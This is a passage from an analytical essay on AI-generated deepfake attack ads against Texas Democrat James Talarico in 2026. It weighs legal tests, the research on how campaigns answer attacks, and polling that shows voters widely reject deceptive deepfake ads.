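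By that standard, the faked reading alone seems a weak basis for a criminal charge, because Talarico's words mean roughly the same thing aloud as on the page. Farid may be right that people react differently when they hear them, but even if the impression is harsher, the quotation is true. "So true" and "Oh I love this one too!" are stronger grounds for a charge, because they show the fake Talarico taking a present-day delight in the words that the real one had not expressed.

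The NRSC would reply that "so true" was close to accurate because Talarico still held the principles behind the posts, and it might well win that argument. "Should have been a preacher" is a joke, and "Oh I remember this one" is harmless. A prosecutor would then have to prove that a few words of self-congratulation in a video marked as AI materially deceived Texans.

The label makes this even harder, though it should not settle the matter. Minnesota's test depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe, and Farid did not notice the NRSC's label the first time he watched. A court could sensibly hold that a label protects an advertiser only if people are likely to see it. Kohls's parody was safer because viewers could tell it was fake largely from its absurdity.

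A labeling rule would be easier to defend and apply than a ban. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, the Supreme Court also upheld disclaimers on political ads because they do not stop anyone from speaking. *Kohls* suggests that a state cannot require a label so large that it fills the screen, but a label can be much smaller than that and still be easier to read than faint type in a corner. A rule requiring steady, legible text would have applied to the March ad without anyone having to judge whether Talarico really loved his old posts. The NRSC could have complied by enlarging the two-word label, without cutting "so true" from the ad.

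## The Bulwark's case for answering with authenticity

In an article for The Bulwark the week after the ad came out, the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath argued that Talarico should own his old posts and keep showing voters the real candidate. Talarico could do this without waiting for a legislature or a court. Flugrath is a communications director at Fair Fight Action, a voting rights group founded by the Georgia Democrat Stacey Abrams. He was advising his own side and chose his examples to suit that purpose.

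### Making Talarico seem "off"

Flugrath thinks the NRSC wanted to make Talarico, who comes across as a normal, grounded teacher, seem subtly "off", and had no interest in debating his ideas. He points to production choices that don't show up in a transcript. The text of the posts covers the fake Talarico's mouth, which makes his face harder to read, and a hollow, echoing voice repeats words such as "white men" and "pronouns". "FAHH", a scream that TikTok users were adding to clips of painful hits and failures in 2025, follows the Planned Parenthood post. Flugrath thinks the NRSC used it to make a teenager's conviction look embarrassing.

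This account fits the ad better than the NRSC's does. The NRSC would not have needed an echo or a scream if it only wanted to "visualize" some posts. But Flugrath probably reads too much into the covered mouth. On-screen text lets people follow a video with the sound off, and it also hides the lips, where a mismatch with the audio is easiest to see.

Flugrath bases his theory of why such tricks work on *The Political Brain* (2007), by the psychologist Drew Westen. Westen argues that voters react to music, voice and facial expression well before they consider any argument. One of his examples is the 1988 ad about Willie Horton, a Black man who attacked a couple while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. The ad helped George H.W. Bush against Michael Dukakis. Flugrath takes from Westen the advice to skip fact-checks and answer an emotional attack with a display of character.

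Flugrath also says that the NRSC in effect made a trailer for Talarico's core values by having him condemn radical violence, defend trans people and talk about his faith. It is hard to see how the 85-second ad could do this and also make him seem abnormal to the same viewer. Perhaps Democrats saw his values in it while swing voters found him odd. If so, embracing the ad's message would mostly please people who already supported Talarico.

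### The shutdown poll

Flugrath argues that AI attacks don't change minds, citing the NRSC's deepfake of Chuck Schumer from the October 2025 government shutdown. An NBC News poll soon afterward found that 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown, while 42% blamed Democrats. Flugrath grants that the deepfake may have got views on X but doubts it persuaded anyone in real life.

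The poll can't show what effect the deepfake had, because it didn't compare people who saw the video with similar people who didn't. Republicans could have been losing the argument for other reasons and still have gained a little from the video. The poll covered 1,000 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Flugrath also omits that, according to NBC News' *Poll: Republicans shoulder more shutdown blame* (2025), the share blaming Democrats was the highest in 30 years of the network's polling on shutdowns. A Republican could cite that figure to argue that the deepfake worked, but that argument would be as poorly justified as Flugrath's claim that it failed.

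Polls from before and after the video are a bit more informative. On October 16, the day before the NRSC released it, Oppenheim (2025) reported for ABC News in *Polls show Americans blame both parties equally* that blame for the shutdown had evened out after leaning more toward one side. Navigator Research, which writes polling guides for advocates, asked about blame repeatedly. Its *Government Shutdown Week 3* (Seifert, Russell and colleagues, 2025) found no shift in the two weeks before October 22. A week later, *Government Shutdown Week 4* (Russell, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap had widened from 10 points to 14, with more people blaming Republicans.

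In Navigator's polling, blame moved slightly away from Democrats after the deepfake. This is better evidence for Flugrath's case than the poll he used, but food benefits were also coming under threat that week, which gave voters a much bigger reason to be angry with the party in power.

### "I approve this message"

Flugrath's best example of his advice is a post by Talarico. On a Tuesday in March, apparently the day before the deepfake came out, the NRSC's X account posted a clip of Talarico speaking in a Texas church. It put a siren emoji above his words, which began, "Christ is the immigrant deported without due process." Talarico reposted the clip with the comment "I approve this message." Flugrath writes that the repost "outperformed" the Republican post sixfold.

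That figure measures engagement on X, where Talarico had many followers who already liked him. A supporter in Oregon can repost a video but can't vote in Texas, and an undecided voter in Lubbock may never have seen it. Reposting the attack also showed it to more people, which he presumably wanted.

More importantly, the clip was real. Liberal Currents' *Right-Wing Attacks on James Talarico*, an essay sympathetic to him, notes that the NRSC quoted him verbatim. Talarico had chosen those words for an audience, and they covered Social Security as well as immigration, so he could approve all of it. If he had written "I approve this message" over the March ad, he would have been approving "so true" and the rest of the invented commentary.

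AlterNet's *GOP attack on Texas Democrat collapses*, a partisan account of the repost, also mentions a more impressive result. In February, CBS lawyers kept Stephen Colbert from broadcasting an interview with Talarico, so the show put it on YouTube, where it drew more than 9 million views. His campaign raised over $2.5 million within 24 hours. Donating shows stronger support than reposting, and the donations suggest that attention to the real Talarico helped him a lot. But many commenters said they watched only because of the controversy, and the interview was not competing with a fake.

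Flugrath's other example is Nikki Fried, a first-time candidate whose 2018 race he worked on. Fried ran for agriculture commissioner in Florida on water and land protection, background checks for concealed weapons, and medical marijuana. She was the only Democrat to win statewide that year, and Flugrath credits this to her being herself and focusing on problems people felt. But she won by fewer than 7,000 votes out of about eight million, while Bill Nelson, the state's Democratic senator, lost by about 10,000. Almost anything could have caused differences that small, and nobody had made a deepfake of Fried. Talarico's own win in November is also only one case.

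### Owning posts that were real

Flugrath claims that AI misrepresentation works well only when voters never see the real candidate in action. He mentions Talarico's town halls, an interview on Fox News and a hearing in which he quoted scripture against a bill to put the Ten Commandments in every classroom. A voter who has watched Talarico answer questions for an hour would have some protection against a deepfake that shows him admiring his own tweets.

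Republicans were also using the same footage to attack Talarico. Cooper described them going through "years of candid on-camera musings" for material. One of their favorites, according to The Texas Tribune, came from an April 2021 committee hearing in which Talarico said that modern science recognizes six biological sexes. He was asking how a bill on school sports would treat intersex children, and he went on to list the chromosomal variations he meant. He said the number had surprised him too. The full exchange is much more reasonable than the excerpt, but a Democrat in Texas still wouldn't choose to show it to swing voters.

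The main difficulty with telling Talarico to stand by his posts is that doing so could lose him more votes. An undecided voter who disliked a post from 2021 might have assumed he had changed his mind until he proudly defended it. Denying the posts could not have prevented them from losing him votes, though, because he wrote them and anyone could check.

The Tribune compared "God is nonbinary" to Beto O'Rourke's promise after the massacre in El Paso, "Hell yes, we're going to take your AR-15". Nobody doubted that O'Rourke meant it, but the line was still a problem for his 2022 campaign for governor. Flugrath doesn't discuss the possibility that a voter may find a candidate authentic and vote against him because he means what he says.

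Talarico told The New York Times that he held to the principles in his posts but would probably have phrased them differently. This fell short of the "doubling down" Flugrath wanted, but it was probably wiser. He kept the part of each post that he could defend to most Texans and gave up the wording, which the NRSC was using. His answer was also no less authentic, since most people wince at some of what they wrote online years ago.

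Talarico could have said both that he wrote the posts and that the NRSC made up the remarks that come between them in the ad. Flugrath's article, like Ennis's March statements, never mentions the made-up remarks.

### How candidates recover from an attack

Researchers have tested several ways of answering an attack, mostly with ordinary ads and fictional candidates. Their results are a reasonable guide here because WashU reported that, in the Elizabeth Warren experiment, a deepfake lowered opinions of its target about as much as a conventional negative ad.

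In *He Said, She Said* (Craig and Rippere, 2016), 662 registered voters read about a US House race in which the challenger accused the incumbent of profiting from office, for instance by renting space from a brother at an inflated price. Support for the incumbent fell from 50.3% to 32.2%. Each participant then read one of five replies: a denial, a counterattack, a complaint about mudslinging, a justification that accepted responsibility but played down the harm, or a "counterimage", a positive message meant to replace the attacker's picture of the candidate.

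All of the replies except the complaint about mudslinging repaired the damage about equally well. Denial won back 23.1 points for male incumbents and 12.9 for female ones, while justification won back 17.5 for men and 32.2 for women. Even these gaps between men and women were not statistically significant, because only about 66 people read each reply from a male candidate and about 66 read it from a female one. The numbers are therefore too rough to rank the four replies that worked.

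The counterimage is closest to what Flugrath recommends. When Craig and Rippere split the voters by party, it did not significantly change how any group intended to vote, though it improved opinions of the incumbent. An earlier experiment with 278 undergraduates had more favorable results. University of Florida's *Negative political ads pack punch with voters who trust politicians* (2012) reports that a counterimage could work as well as a counterattack, or better in some circumstances. Craig, who ran both experiments, said, "You can be tough and still remain positive," but this kind of ad probably takes more creativity and leaves less room for error.

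The poor result for complaints about mudslinging suggests that Ennis's March statement to CNN was a weak response. He criticized Talarico's opponents for making deepfakes but did not answer anything in the ad. The comparison is not exact, because calling a video fake is more specific than calling it dirty, but he still gave voters no reason to think better of Talarico's posts.

Flugrath's advice to skip fact-checks looks weaker given the findings in *Countering Implicit Appeals* (Tokeshi and Mendelberg, 2015). Tokeshi and Mendelberg studied attacks that hint at race without mentioning it, as the Horton ad did. They modeled theirs on a 2008 ad linking Barack Obama to a disgraced former mayor of Detroit. In their main experiment, 766 white Americans read about a Senate candidate whose opponent had criticized him for pardoning a violent criminal, and the researchers varied the race of both the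 candidate and the criminal. Some participants then read the candidate's explanation that the trial judge had recommended the decision and a bipartisan board had approved it 5–0. That explanation raised the candidate's standing in three of the four racial pairings. Changing the subject to the economy helped in only one, and calling the ad a negative attack that stirred up fear helped in none.

Facts can evidently counter an emotional attack if they explain what the candidate did. The Senate candidate gave a reason for something he had really done, and Talarico's posts needed the same kind of answer. In the experiment Petrova described, fact-checks did not repair the reputations of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma after people saw fake videos of them. That result seems to favor Westen, but those fact-checks refuted the statements in the videos rather than explaining something the politicians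 had done.

Talarico had a good reason to give for one of them, his post on radicalized white men, which was based on a Homeland Security report. A finding from Trump's own administration would carry some weight with Republicans, much as the bipartisan board did in the experiment. The finding was narrower than Talarico's claim, but a short reply citing it would have defended the post better than silence or defiance.

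### Silence, and replies that last

The University of Florida researchers called failing to respond a very risky strategy, and Tokeshi and Mendelberg found that ignoring the attack did almost nothing to repair the damage. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians who falsely called a scandal reported in text "fake news" kept more support than those who said nothing or apologized. For Talarico, such a lie would have been indefensible, and disastrous once reporters produced the original posts.

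These experiments make silence look worse than it may be in a real campaign. The researchers show every participant the attack, so a reply cannot spread it further, whereas a loud reply to the NRSC's video in March could have. The harm from leaving an attack unanswered may also be modest. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, a review of studies on negative campaigning, concludes that attacks reduce positive feelings toward the target modestly at best, and toward the attacker more consistently. A quiet response to an obscure ad is therefore sensible, though the case for it weakens as more people see the ad.

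Once an ad has spread widely, the design of a reply matters as well as its content. In *Poison Parasite Counter*, Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2021) tested rebuttals placed on a copy of a rival's ad. Participants saw an ad for a fictional candidate, Walter McKinley, and later a response that made the same points either on a replica of his ad or in an unrelated design. In the second of seven experiments, both versions hurt McKinley equally when researchers asked right away. After some unrelated material and another look at his original ad, participants who had seen the replica were considerably less willing to vote for him than the others, by 0.63 standard deviations, because his ad now reminded them of the case against it.

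"I approve this message" partly took this form, since the reply sat directly above the attack, but it contained no rebuttal for viewers to remember. Talarico could have stamped "he never said this" over each invented remark in the March ad. Viewers who saw the original again would then tend to recall the correction. The ad he released that autumn, in which he walks among televisions playing the attacks, was closer to this approach than anything he did in March.

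### Warning voters in advance

A campaign can also try to answer an attack before it comes. In what communication researchers call inoculation, the campaign warns voters that an attack is coming and gives them a mild version of it with a rebuttal, so that they have counterarguments ready. Pfau and colleagues tested this by direct mail on voters in a Midwestern city during the 1988 presidential race and found that it protected candidates better than refuting the attack afterward. A dissertation, *Efficacy of inoculation strategies in promoting resistance to political attack messages*, found that it also helped against attacks in political ads and televised debates.

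Talarico's campaign had time to do this, since Fox News ran its story about one of the posts six months before the ad. His victory speech was only half an inoculation, because he warned of an attack without saying what it would be or how to answer it.

Being specific probably matters. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, general tips on spotting false news did almost nothing for the participants who read them. Teaching people the tactics behind misinformation looks more promising. A newer study, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), found the effect its title describes, but it measured how people judged claims, not what they thought of a candidate under attack. Also, 15% of those assigned to learn about the tactics dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. Voters scrolling on their phones would presumably be less patient than people who had signed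 up for a survey.

### What Kreps meant by authenticity

Like Flugrath, Sarah Kreps of Cornell stressed authenticity when she spoke to Axios in September, after Paxton released his own deepfake of Talarico. She said voters "want authenticity, not AI-generated slop", and thought Paxton risked "conflating himself with all this AI backlash".

This supports Flugrath's hunch that a deepfake can hurt the side that makes it. So does Scott Brennen's experiment with labeled ads, in which viewers rated the sponsor slightly lower. The risk was greater for Paxton than it had been for the NRSC, because Texans could vote against him.

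But Kreps was advising on how to attack Talarico, and she recommended letting his quotes "speak for themselves". If voters want authenticity, an attacker can offer it too. An authentic version of the March ad would have been five dated screenshots, and Talarico would have had no fake to complain about. Flugrath treats authenticity as belonging to Talarico, but the most authentic material in the ad was the part that hurt him.

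### A reply or a ban

Flugrath thinks voters will see through the distortion if they know the candidate, and his article doesn't ask for a law. Public Citizen, by contrast, used Common Dreams to urge Congress to ban deceptive deepfakes, arguing that voters have no realistic way to recognize them.

A reply and a deepfake law mostly address different problems. A reply can begin the same day and can deal with the real posts, which no deepfake law would cover. A law might deter the next ad, and it would protect candidates who can't answer for themselves. Talarico was well known and had a social media team and millions of dollars. A candidate for county commissioner might have only a few hundred followers, so countering a deepfake with authentic video wouldn't help much.

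Answering deepfakes and banning them do conflict in court. Judge Mendez struck down most of California's ban partly because candidates could answer deceptive videos with speech of their own, so every successful reply gives opponents of a ban another example of speech working. It is also awkward for one candidate to do both. Talarico could not easily say "I approve this message" and demand that the NRSC take the message down. He could have stood by his posts while objecting to the 30 invented words, and left Public Citizen to argue for the law.

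## Online sympathy and what polls say about voters

Some people who saw the March ad online sided with Talarico in their comments. The idea that the ad won him sympathy rests on comments like these, which cannot show that he gained support. Polls of more representative groups of Americans have found that the overwhelming majority disapprove of deepfake ads in general, but it is much less certain whether voters act on that disapproval.

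### Friendly comments

In the days after the ad came out, people reposted Dale's CNN article on small discussion forums. The replies ranged from anger at Republicans to advice that Talarico stand by "God is nonbinary", his most criticized line. Someone who gives that advice probably liked the line before the NRSC used it against him, so such replies reveal little about the voters the ad might have moved. The replies would also be hard to count, because many of these forums automatically copy posts from one another and a single discussion can appear on several sites.

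News and entertainment sites also pass reactions on. Comic Sands, whose political stories often collect social media posts, covered the ad on March 13, and Common Dreams embedded an X post in its article. Writers tend to pick posts because they are angry, funny or in agreement with the article, and writers have no particular reason to look for typical ones.

Commenters also select themselves. People who found the ad mildly distasteful or mildly amusing rarely write anything. Those who do write tend to have strong feelings about politics, and most of them probably chose a side long ago. Many also could not vote in this race. If American commenters were spread across the country in proportion to population, only about 9% would live in Texas.

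Shares are even harder to interpret, since the total includes both Republicans who enjoy the ad and Democrats who are disgusted by it. FiftyPlusOne speculates that AI campaign videos spread mostly among online influencers who already support the candidate, which can help with fundraising but doesn't necessarily win a local election. Sympathy for the target of such videos may well spread the same way. Flugrath, who used engagement figures to argue that Talarico's own repost had succeeded, also called the ad's style "a very online phenomenon" in The Bulwark.

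To show that the ad increased support for Talarico, a researcher would need to know what the commenters thought of him on March 10. A loyal Democrat who became angrier on March 11 can still cast only one vote, but anger can also help a campaign by prompting donations, including from people outside Texas. A jump in donations just after the ad would therefore be better evidence of sympathy than a page of comments, although most of the donors would probably have been supporters already.

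### Could Texas polls have detected an effect?

Polls of Texans from before and after March 11 would cover the right people, but the effect of one online video would be hard to detect in them. Suppose a pollster interviewed 1,000 Texas voters just before the ad and another 1,000 two weeks later. With Talarico near 50%, each poll would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points on his share of the vote. The margin on the change in his share would be about 4.4 points, because both polls contribute error, and the margin on the change in his lead would be nearly 9. The pollster would need about 19,000 people in each poll to measure the change in his share with a margin of one point.

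The real effect was probably much smaller than 4.4 points. As an illustration, if 5% of Texas voters saw the ad and it moved Talarico's support among them by four points, which would be a lot for a single ad, his statewide support would change by 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

The timing also made polls hard to compare. Talarico had won the nomination only eight days before the ad, and the 45% of Democratic primary voters who had backed Crockett were still getting used to him. In the same few weeks, Republicans were spreading his old remarks, the New York Post reported his campaign's donation to a group that wanted to cut police budgets, and he gave interviews as the nominee. Cornyn and Paxton were also attacking each other ahead of their Republican runoff. Pollsters had to ask about both as possible opponents, and a voter could easily prefer Talarico to one but not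 the other.

Any of this could have moved his poll numbers by more than the ad did. A rise or fall in late March therefore would not show whether the NRSC's ad had caused a backlash or persuaded anyone. Researchers can separate an ad's effect from everything else only by showing it to some people and not to others, as they have done many times with ordinary attack ads.

### The backlash effect before AI

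Attack ads can hurt the attacker. In 1999 Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and two colleagues pooled the existing experiments and surveys in a meta-analysis. Most of the effects were close to zero, with about as many negative as positive. People did like the target of an attack less, but their liking for the sponsor fell even more.

The research literature more than doubled over the next eight years, and its quality improved. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) reviewed it again in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* and reached the same main conclusions. They still found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning has the effects its practitioners intend.

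This makes a backlash against the March ad plausible, but it does not support the claim that the ad made people warmer toward Talarico. In the pooled results from 1999, the target also became less popular after the attack. A targeted candidate can still benefit in a two-person race if the opponent loses more popularity, but the attacker in March was the NRSC, which had no nominee yet.

The 2007 finding is also an average over many different ads. Some attacks probably work very well and others badly, so an average near zero doesn't show which kind the March ad was.

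The Polarization Research Lab adds that attacks reduce good feelings toward the target only at certain times and among the small groups of people who are receptive to negativity. The effect on how people vote is generally fleeting. This fits the Pelosi and Buma experiment, in which most of the damage was gone within a week.

In that experiment, fact-checks did not restore the reputations of Pelosi and Buma, but the lab cites a 2015 study by Kim Fridkin and colleagues as evidence that fact-checking effectively counters negative ads that use misinformation. Fact-checkers could refute the invented commentary in the March ad, but they would have had to confirm that the five posts were real.

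### Do voters punish a party for deepfakes?

The research that Lau and colleagues reviewed predates deepfakes, and voters may react more harshly to a fake video than to an ordinary attack. Scott Brennen's experiment at New York University gave some support to this idea. Participants turned slightly against fictional candidates whose attack ads carried an AI label. Engadget reported that they also rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when ads promoting them carried the label.

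A larger experiment with real parties found no such penalty. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) recruited 4,451 Americans in June 2024, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read a short text about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive, others read one about Republican candidates doing so, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the parties.

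Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's deception were more likely than the control group to see a violation of campaign norms, but they did not rate the party any lower, and neither did its opponents or independents. Because an experiment can miss an effect if it is too small, Jungherr and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to disregard. The tests ruled out any substantial change in all three groups.

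Brennen's viewers knew nothing about his fictional candidates apart from the ads, so a label could easily affect their opinion. Americans have had years to form opinions of the Republican Party, and another unflattering fact about it doesn't change those opinions much. Jungherr and colleagues also asked about the parties rather than the particular candidates who had used AI, and a voter could think less of one politician without thinking less of a whole party. Brennen's result may apply better to a deepfake by Paxton's own campaign, but Jungherr and colleagues' experiment with real parties is a closer match for the March ad, because the NRSC is part of the party.

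This result is not conclusive, partly because the participants read about deepfakes but did not watch any. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that short texts may underestimate the effect of repeatedly seeing vivid videos, hearing news coverage of them and talking about them with friends. They also ran the experiment in 2024, when far fewer Americans had seen an AI campaign ad.

The texts did change people's opinion of AI. In a related experiment with 1,985 people, 29% of the control group supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 38% of those who read about deception in campaigns. In the experiment on parties, Democrats also grew more supportive of a stop, whichever party the text accused. A deepfake may therefore damage AI's reputation more than that of the party using it. Public Citizen, which wants legislation, could find this encouraging, but Jungherr and colleagues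 point to gun control as an issue on which lawmakers have not acted despite strong public concern.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a similar gap between judging an organization and acting on that judgment, based on an experiment in the United States and Britain that did not involve deepfakes. In both countries, people thought worse of a political organization when its outreach went through AI and were more inclined to avoid its future campaigns, but their willingness to participate did not change. Among Americans, the estimated effect on willingness to participate was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.21.

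### Nine in ten call it unacceptable

The foundation of the AAPC, the political consultants' trade group, asked the clearest survey question about ads of this kind in a national study of 1,568 likely voters, published in October 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reports that 95% found it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video that shows an opponent "saying something they never actually said". Even if a notice disclosed the AI, 93% found it unacceptable.

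Shuham reports that about nine in ten respondents to the same survey chose "completely unacceptable", with or without a disclosure. This is compatible with the 95% figure if that figure also includes people who gave a milder form of the same answer.

Sampling error matters little here. For a simple random sample of 1,568 people in which 90% give the same answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,568), or about 1.5 percentage points. The true margin is probably somewhat larger because pollsters weight their samples to match the electorate, but any plausible margin would still leave a large majority.

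The survey is less precise about Texas. If Texans took part in proportion to their share of the population, only about 140 responded, and the margin of error for that group would be about five points. Texans would have to be very unlike other Americans for most of them to approve.

Respondents objected to more than fake opponents. Greenwood reports that 84% also rejected using AI to generate a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, and 80% did so even with disclosure. For AI-written fundraising emails and texts, 51% objected, and 46% did so even with disclosure. Julie Sweet of the AAPC concluded that voters are more comfortable with "back-office stuff" and grow more concerned as AI becomes more useful for deception. But about half disliked even the emails, so some of the 95% must reflect a general dislike of AI in politics.

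In April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,199 Americans about 15 campaign uses of AI and found much the same pattern. Of those surveyed, 68% considered deepfakes for negative campaigning a violation of norms, but 53% considered plain transcription one too. The 15-point difference is a better measure of people's objection to deepfakes in particular than the headline figures are.

The AAPC, which sponsored the survey, has told its members that it will condemn, and if necessary sanction, anyone who makes deepfake ads, and that a disclaimer is no excuse. The results fit that policy and also suit a trade group that dislikes mandatory labels, because they suggest that labeling a deepfake of an opponent barely makes it more acceptable. These interests don't make the result wrong, and it would take an extremely slanted question to produce 95% from an evenly divided public.

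Political consultants are more accepting of labeled AI ads than voters are. In an AAPC survey that FiftyPlusOne describes, 68% of consultants working for Republicans said it would be ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI if the campaign disclosed it, as did 56% of those working for Democrats and 41% of nonpartisan consultants. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20%, 11% and 6%. Among voters, by contrast, disclosure made almost no difference. However, the question put to consultants did not mention a fake opponent, and 65% of consultants listed deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns.

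### Other polls in 2026

Americans already distrusted AI in campaigns when the NRSC released its deepfake in March. In a Marist poll from March 2 to 4, a week before the ad came out, 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne.

By September, Americans were nearly as united on what the law should do. *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) reports on a national survey by Catawba College and YouGov in which 85% favored a law against distributing AI-generated content that "falsely depicts" what a candidate or election official said or did. The same share favored requiring labels on AI-generated political content. Many people evidently want both, although a ban on false depictions would make labels much less necessary. Respondents were not asked to weigh a ban against free speech, the issue that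 troubled the courts.

In the same survey, 74% said they would worry at least somewhat that a realistic video of a candidate saying something controversial was fake. Such worry makes it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings. Sarah Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance can become "tiring" and lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

In October, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *Scripps News poll*). Voters can report being fooled only if they found out afterward, so the figure omits anyone who is still fooled. Most deepfake viewers in the Utah experiment would have been in that group if the researchers hadn't corrected them. But "fooled" could mean anything from a moment's confusion to a lasting false belief about a candidate.

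Democrats are somewhat more negative about AI than Republicans, but in both parties more voters consider it mostly bad than mostly good. In a New York Times/Siena poll of registered voters in May, 42% of Democrats said AI was mostly bad and 14% said mostly good, compared with 27% and 22% of Republicans.

Neither Greenwood nor Shuham breaks the 95% down by party, but a total that high limits how far apart the parties could be. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample and accounted for every respondent who did not call the fake video unacceptable, seven in eight Republicans would still have called it unacceptable. Most people who voted for candidates who used deepfakes in 2026 therefore probably disapproved of deepfakes.

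### Does the question describe the March ad?

The March ad mixes real posts with invented remarks, such as the "So true. So true" that Reuters quotes. A video of an opponent "saying something they never said" brings to mind something different, such as a candidate confessing to a crime or insulting voters.

The survey question exactly describes those invented remarks, so anyone who answered it literally would have to call the ad unacceptable for those alone. But people don't usually answer survey questions that literally. Many who rejected the idea in general might have accepted the ad once they learned that the words they found most offensive were real, especially if they disliked Talarico. Others might have objected to the faked reading even without any invented words.

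Catawba and YouGov's wording fits more of the ad because it covers false depictions of a candidate "doing" something, not only saying something. Talarico never read those posts to a camera, so the NRSC's defense that these were his real words would not help it much under that wording.

Small changes in what people picture can change their answers a great deal. In May 2025 the free-speech group FIRE asked 2,005 registered voters about using AI or other digital tools to make a candidate's wrinkles or blemishes less visible in an ad. Only 39% called it unacceptable, and 29% called it acceptable. That edit is very different from the NRSC's, but the March ad also falls well short of a wholly invented scandal, so these two polls can't show what share of voters, between 39% and 95%, would call it unacceptable.

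A pollster could test whether the invented words matter to voters by asking one random group about "an AI video of a candidate reading aloud posts the candidate really wrote", and another about the same video "with added comments the candidate never made". If disapproval was much higher in the second group, voters would be objecting to the 30 invented words. If both groups objected equally, the NRSC would have gained nothing with the public by sticking to the posts. Both questions should mention the label, ideally showing it at its actual size, since "disclosed" in a survey suggests a notice that people can read.

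### From disapproval to votes

In Verasight's May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials like websites, ads and canvassing scripts. That included 23.8% who said much less likely.

If voters really punished candidates for using AI, it would have badly hurt almost everyone on the ballot. In the AAPC's survey of consultants, 59% said they used AI at least weekly, and Democratic campaigns were using it too. A poll respondent who hears about one unnamed candidate using AI can say "less likely" without giving up anything else they care about. In a real election, that person may find that both candidates use AI, never find out, or care much more about abortion or grocery prices.

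Party loyalty also makes voters less likely to act on their disapproval. A Texas Republican who thought the March ad was indecent still had to choose between a Republican nominee and a Democrat who had written that God is nonbinary. The experiment by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that most people in that position would disapprove of the ad but vote as they had intended. Independents could matter more in a close race, but they did not punish the parties in that experiment either.

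Several Democratic strategists told Shuham that voters' concerns about the cost of living, corporate power and political authenticity outweighed any edge Republicans might get from synthetic video. Karthik Ganapathy, co-founder of a Democratic political action committee that wants guardrails on AI, said many Americans see themselves as "on the losing side" of the technology because it threatens jobs and is used to deny insurance claims automatically. On this view, using a deepfake could hurt a candidate indirectly by associating them with something voters already resent, even if voters don't care much about the deepfake itself. The theory is reasonable, though it comes from people who wanted Republicans to lose, and it would apply better to a candidate like Paxton than to a committee few voters have heard of.

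Sweet told Greenwood that campaigns judge the technology by whether it helps them "get to 50 percent plus one". By that standard, a tactic that 95% of voters call unacceptable can still be worth using if it is cheap, gets attention and loses the campaign hardly any votes.

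## What campaigns did after the protest

In the week the March ad came out, Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Dale that synthetic media was "likely to become a routine campaign tool" in both parties through "competitive boundary-pushing". She expected campaigns to copy a rival's new tactic for fear of losing ground.

Republicans behaved as she predicted, and the objections to the March ad don't seem to have slowed them. Democrats mostly avoided such ads, but they had been wary of them before March.

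Protest had some chance of working because fear of embarrassment had restrained campaigns before. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected a bad reaction from the press and the public. The NRSC got that reaction in March, but it did the committee little harm. The law almost certainly allowed the ad, the committee apparently left it up, and the critical coverage brought it more viewers. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the center, told Tuquero that the Trump administration had also made AI imagery seem normal by using it in everyday communications. Republican consultants had more reason to follow Trump's lead than Public Citizen's.

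### The later ads against Talarico

Citizens for Sanity, which released the singing deepfake in June, posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days. The singing deepfake was a 15-second spot that showed him in an outfit like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*. According to Common Dreams, the spot had no AI label and the group was spending six figures on the campaign.

The song was less realistic and less truthful than the March ad. Sandra Cai, who founded a deepfake detection company, thought the song was unlikely to fool most voters but the March ad could influence even savvy ones. The March ad consisted mostly of Talarico's own posts, whereas he never said any of the words in the song. The song drew on a 2023 podcast in which the host asked him what he loved besides family and friends. He named "the trans children who showed up yesterday at the State Capitol" to argue against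 a bill restricting their medical care.

The Republican National Committee had already distorted that answer in March without AI. Its research account on X shortened his reply to the two words "Trans children", and the post drew 1.3 million views. The post was probably more misleading than the song because it looked like an ordinary quotation.

One of the group's other ads showed a disheveled Talarico preaching in the street with "God is nonbinary" on a sign around his neck. Another showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for armed men with tattoos, but omitted the lock on the door that he had mentioned along with the mat. Tuquero found that some of the ads took Talarico's real remarks out of context and others misstated his positions. Together the ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Each appearance on a screen counts as an impression, so the number of people who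 saw them was probably much lower. In the same week, Governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female Talarico. According to Google's Gemini, Google AI had edited or generated most or all of it.

In August the American Principles Project, a conservative group supporting Paxton, remade "Daisy", Lyndon Johnson's 1964 ad in which a girl picks petals off a flower before a nuclear explosion. Raw Story's *'Jail time' calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) describes the new version. The girl picks her petals and then appears in a hospital bed with an oxygen mask, while a deepfake of Talarico as a doctor tells her to "keep counting".

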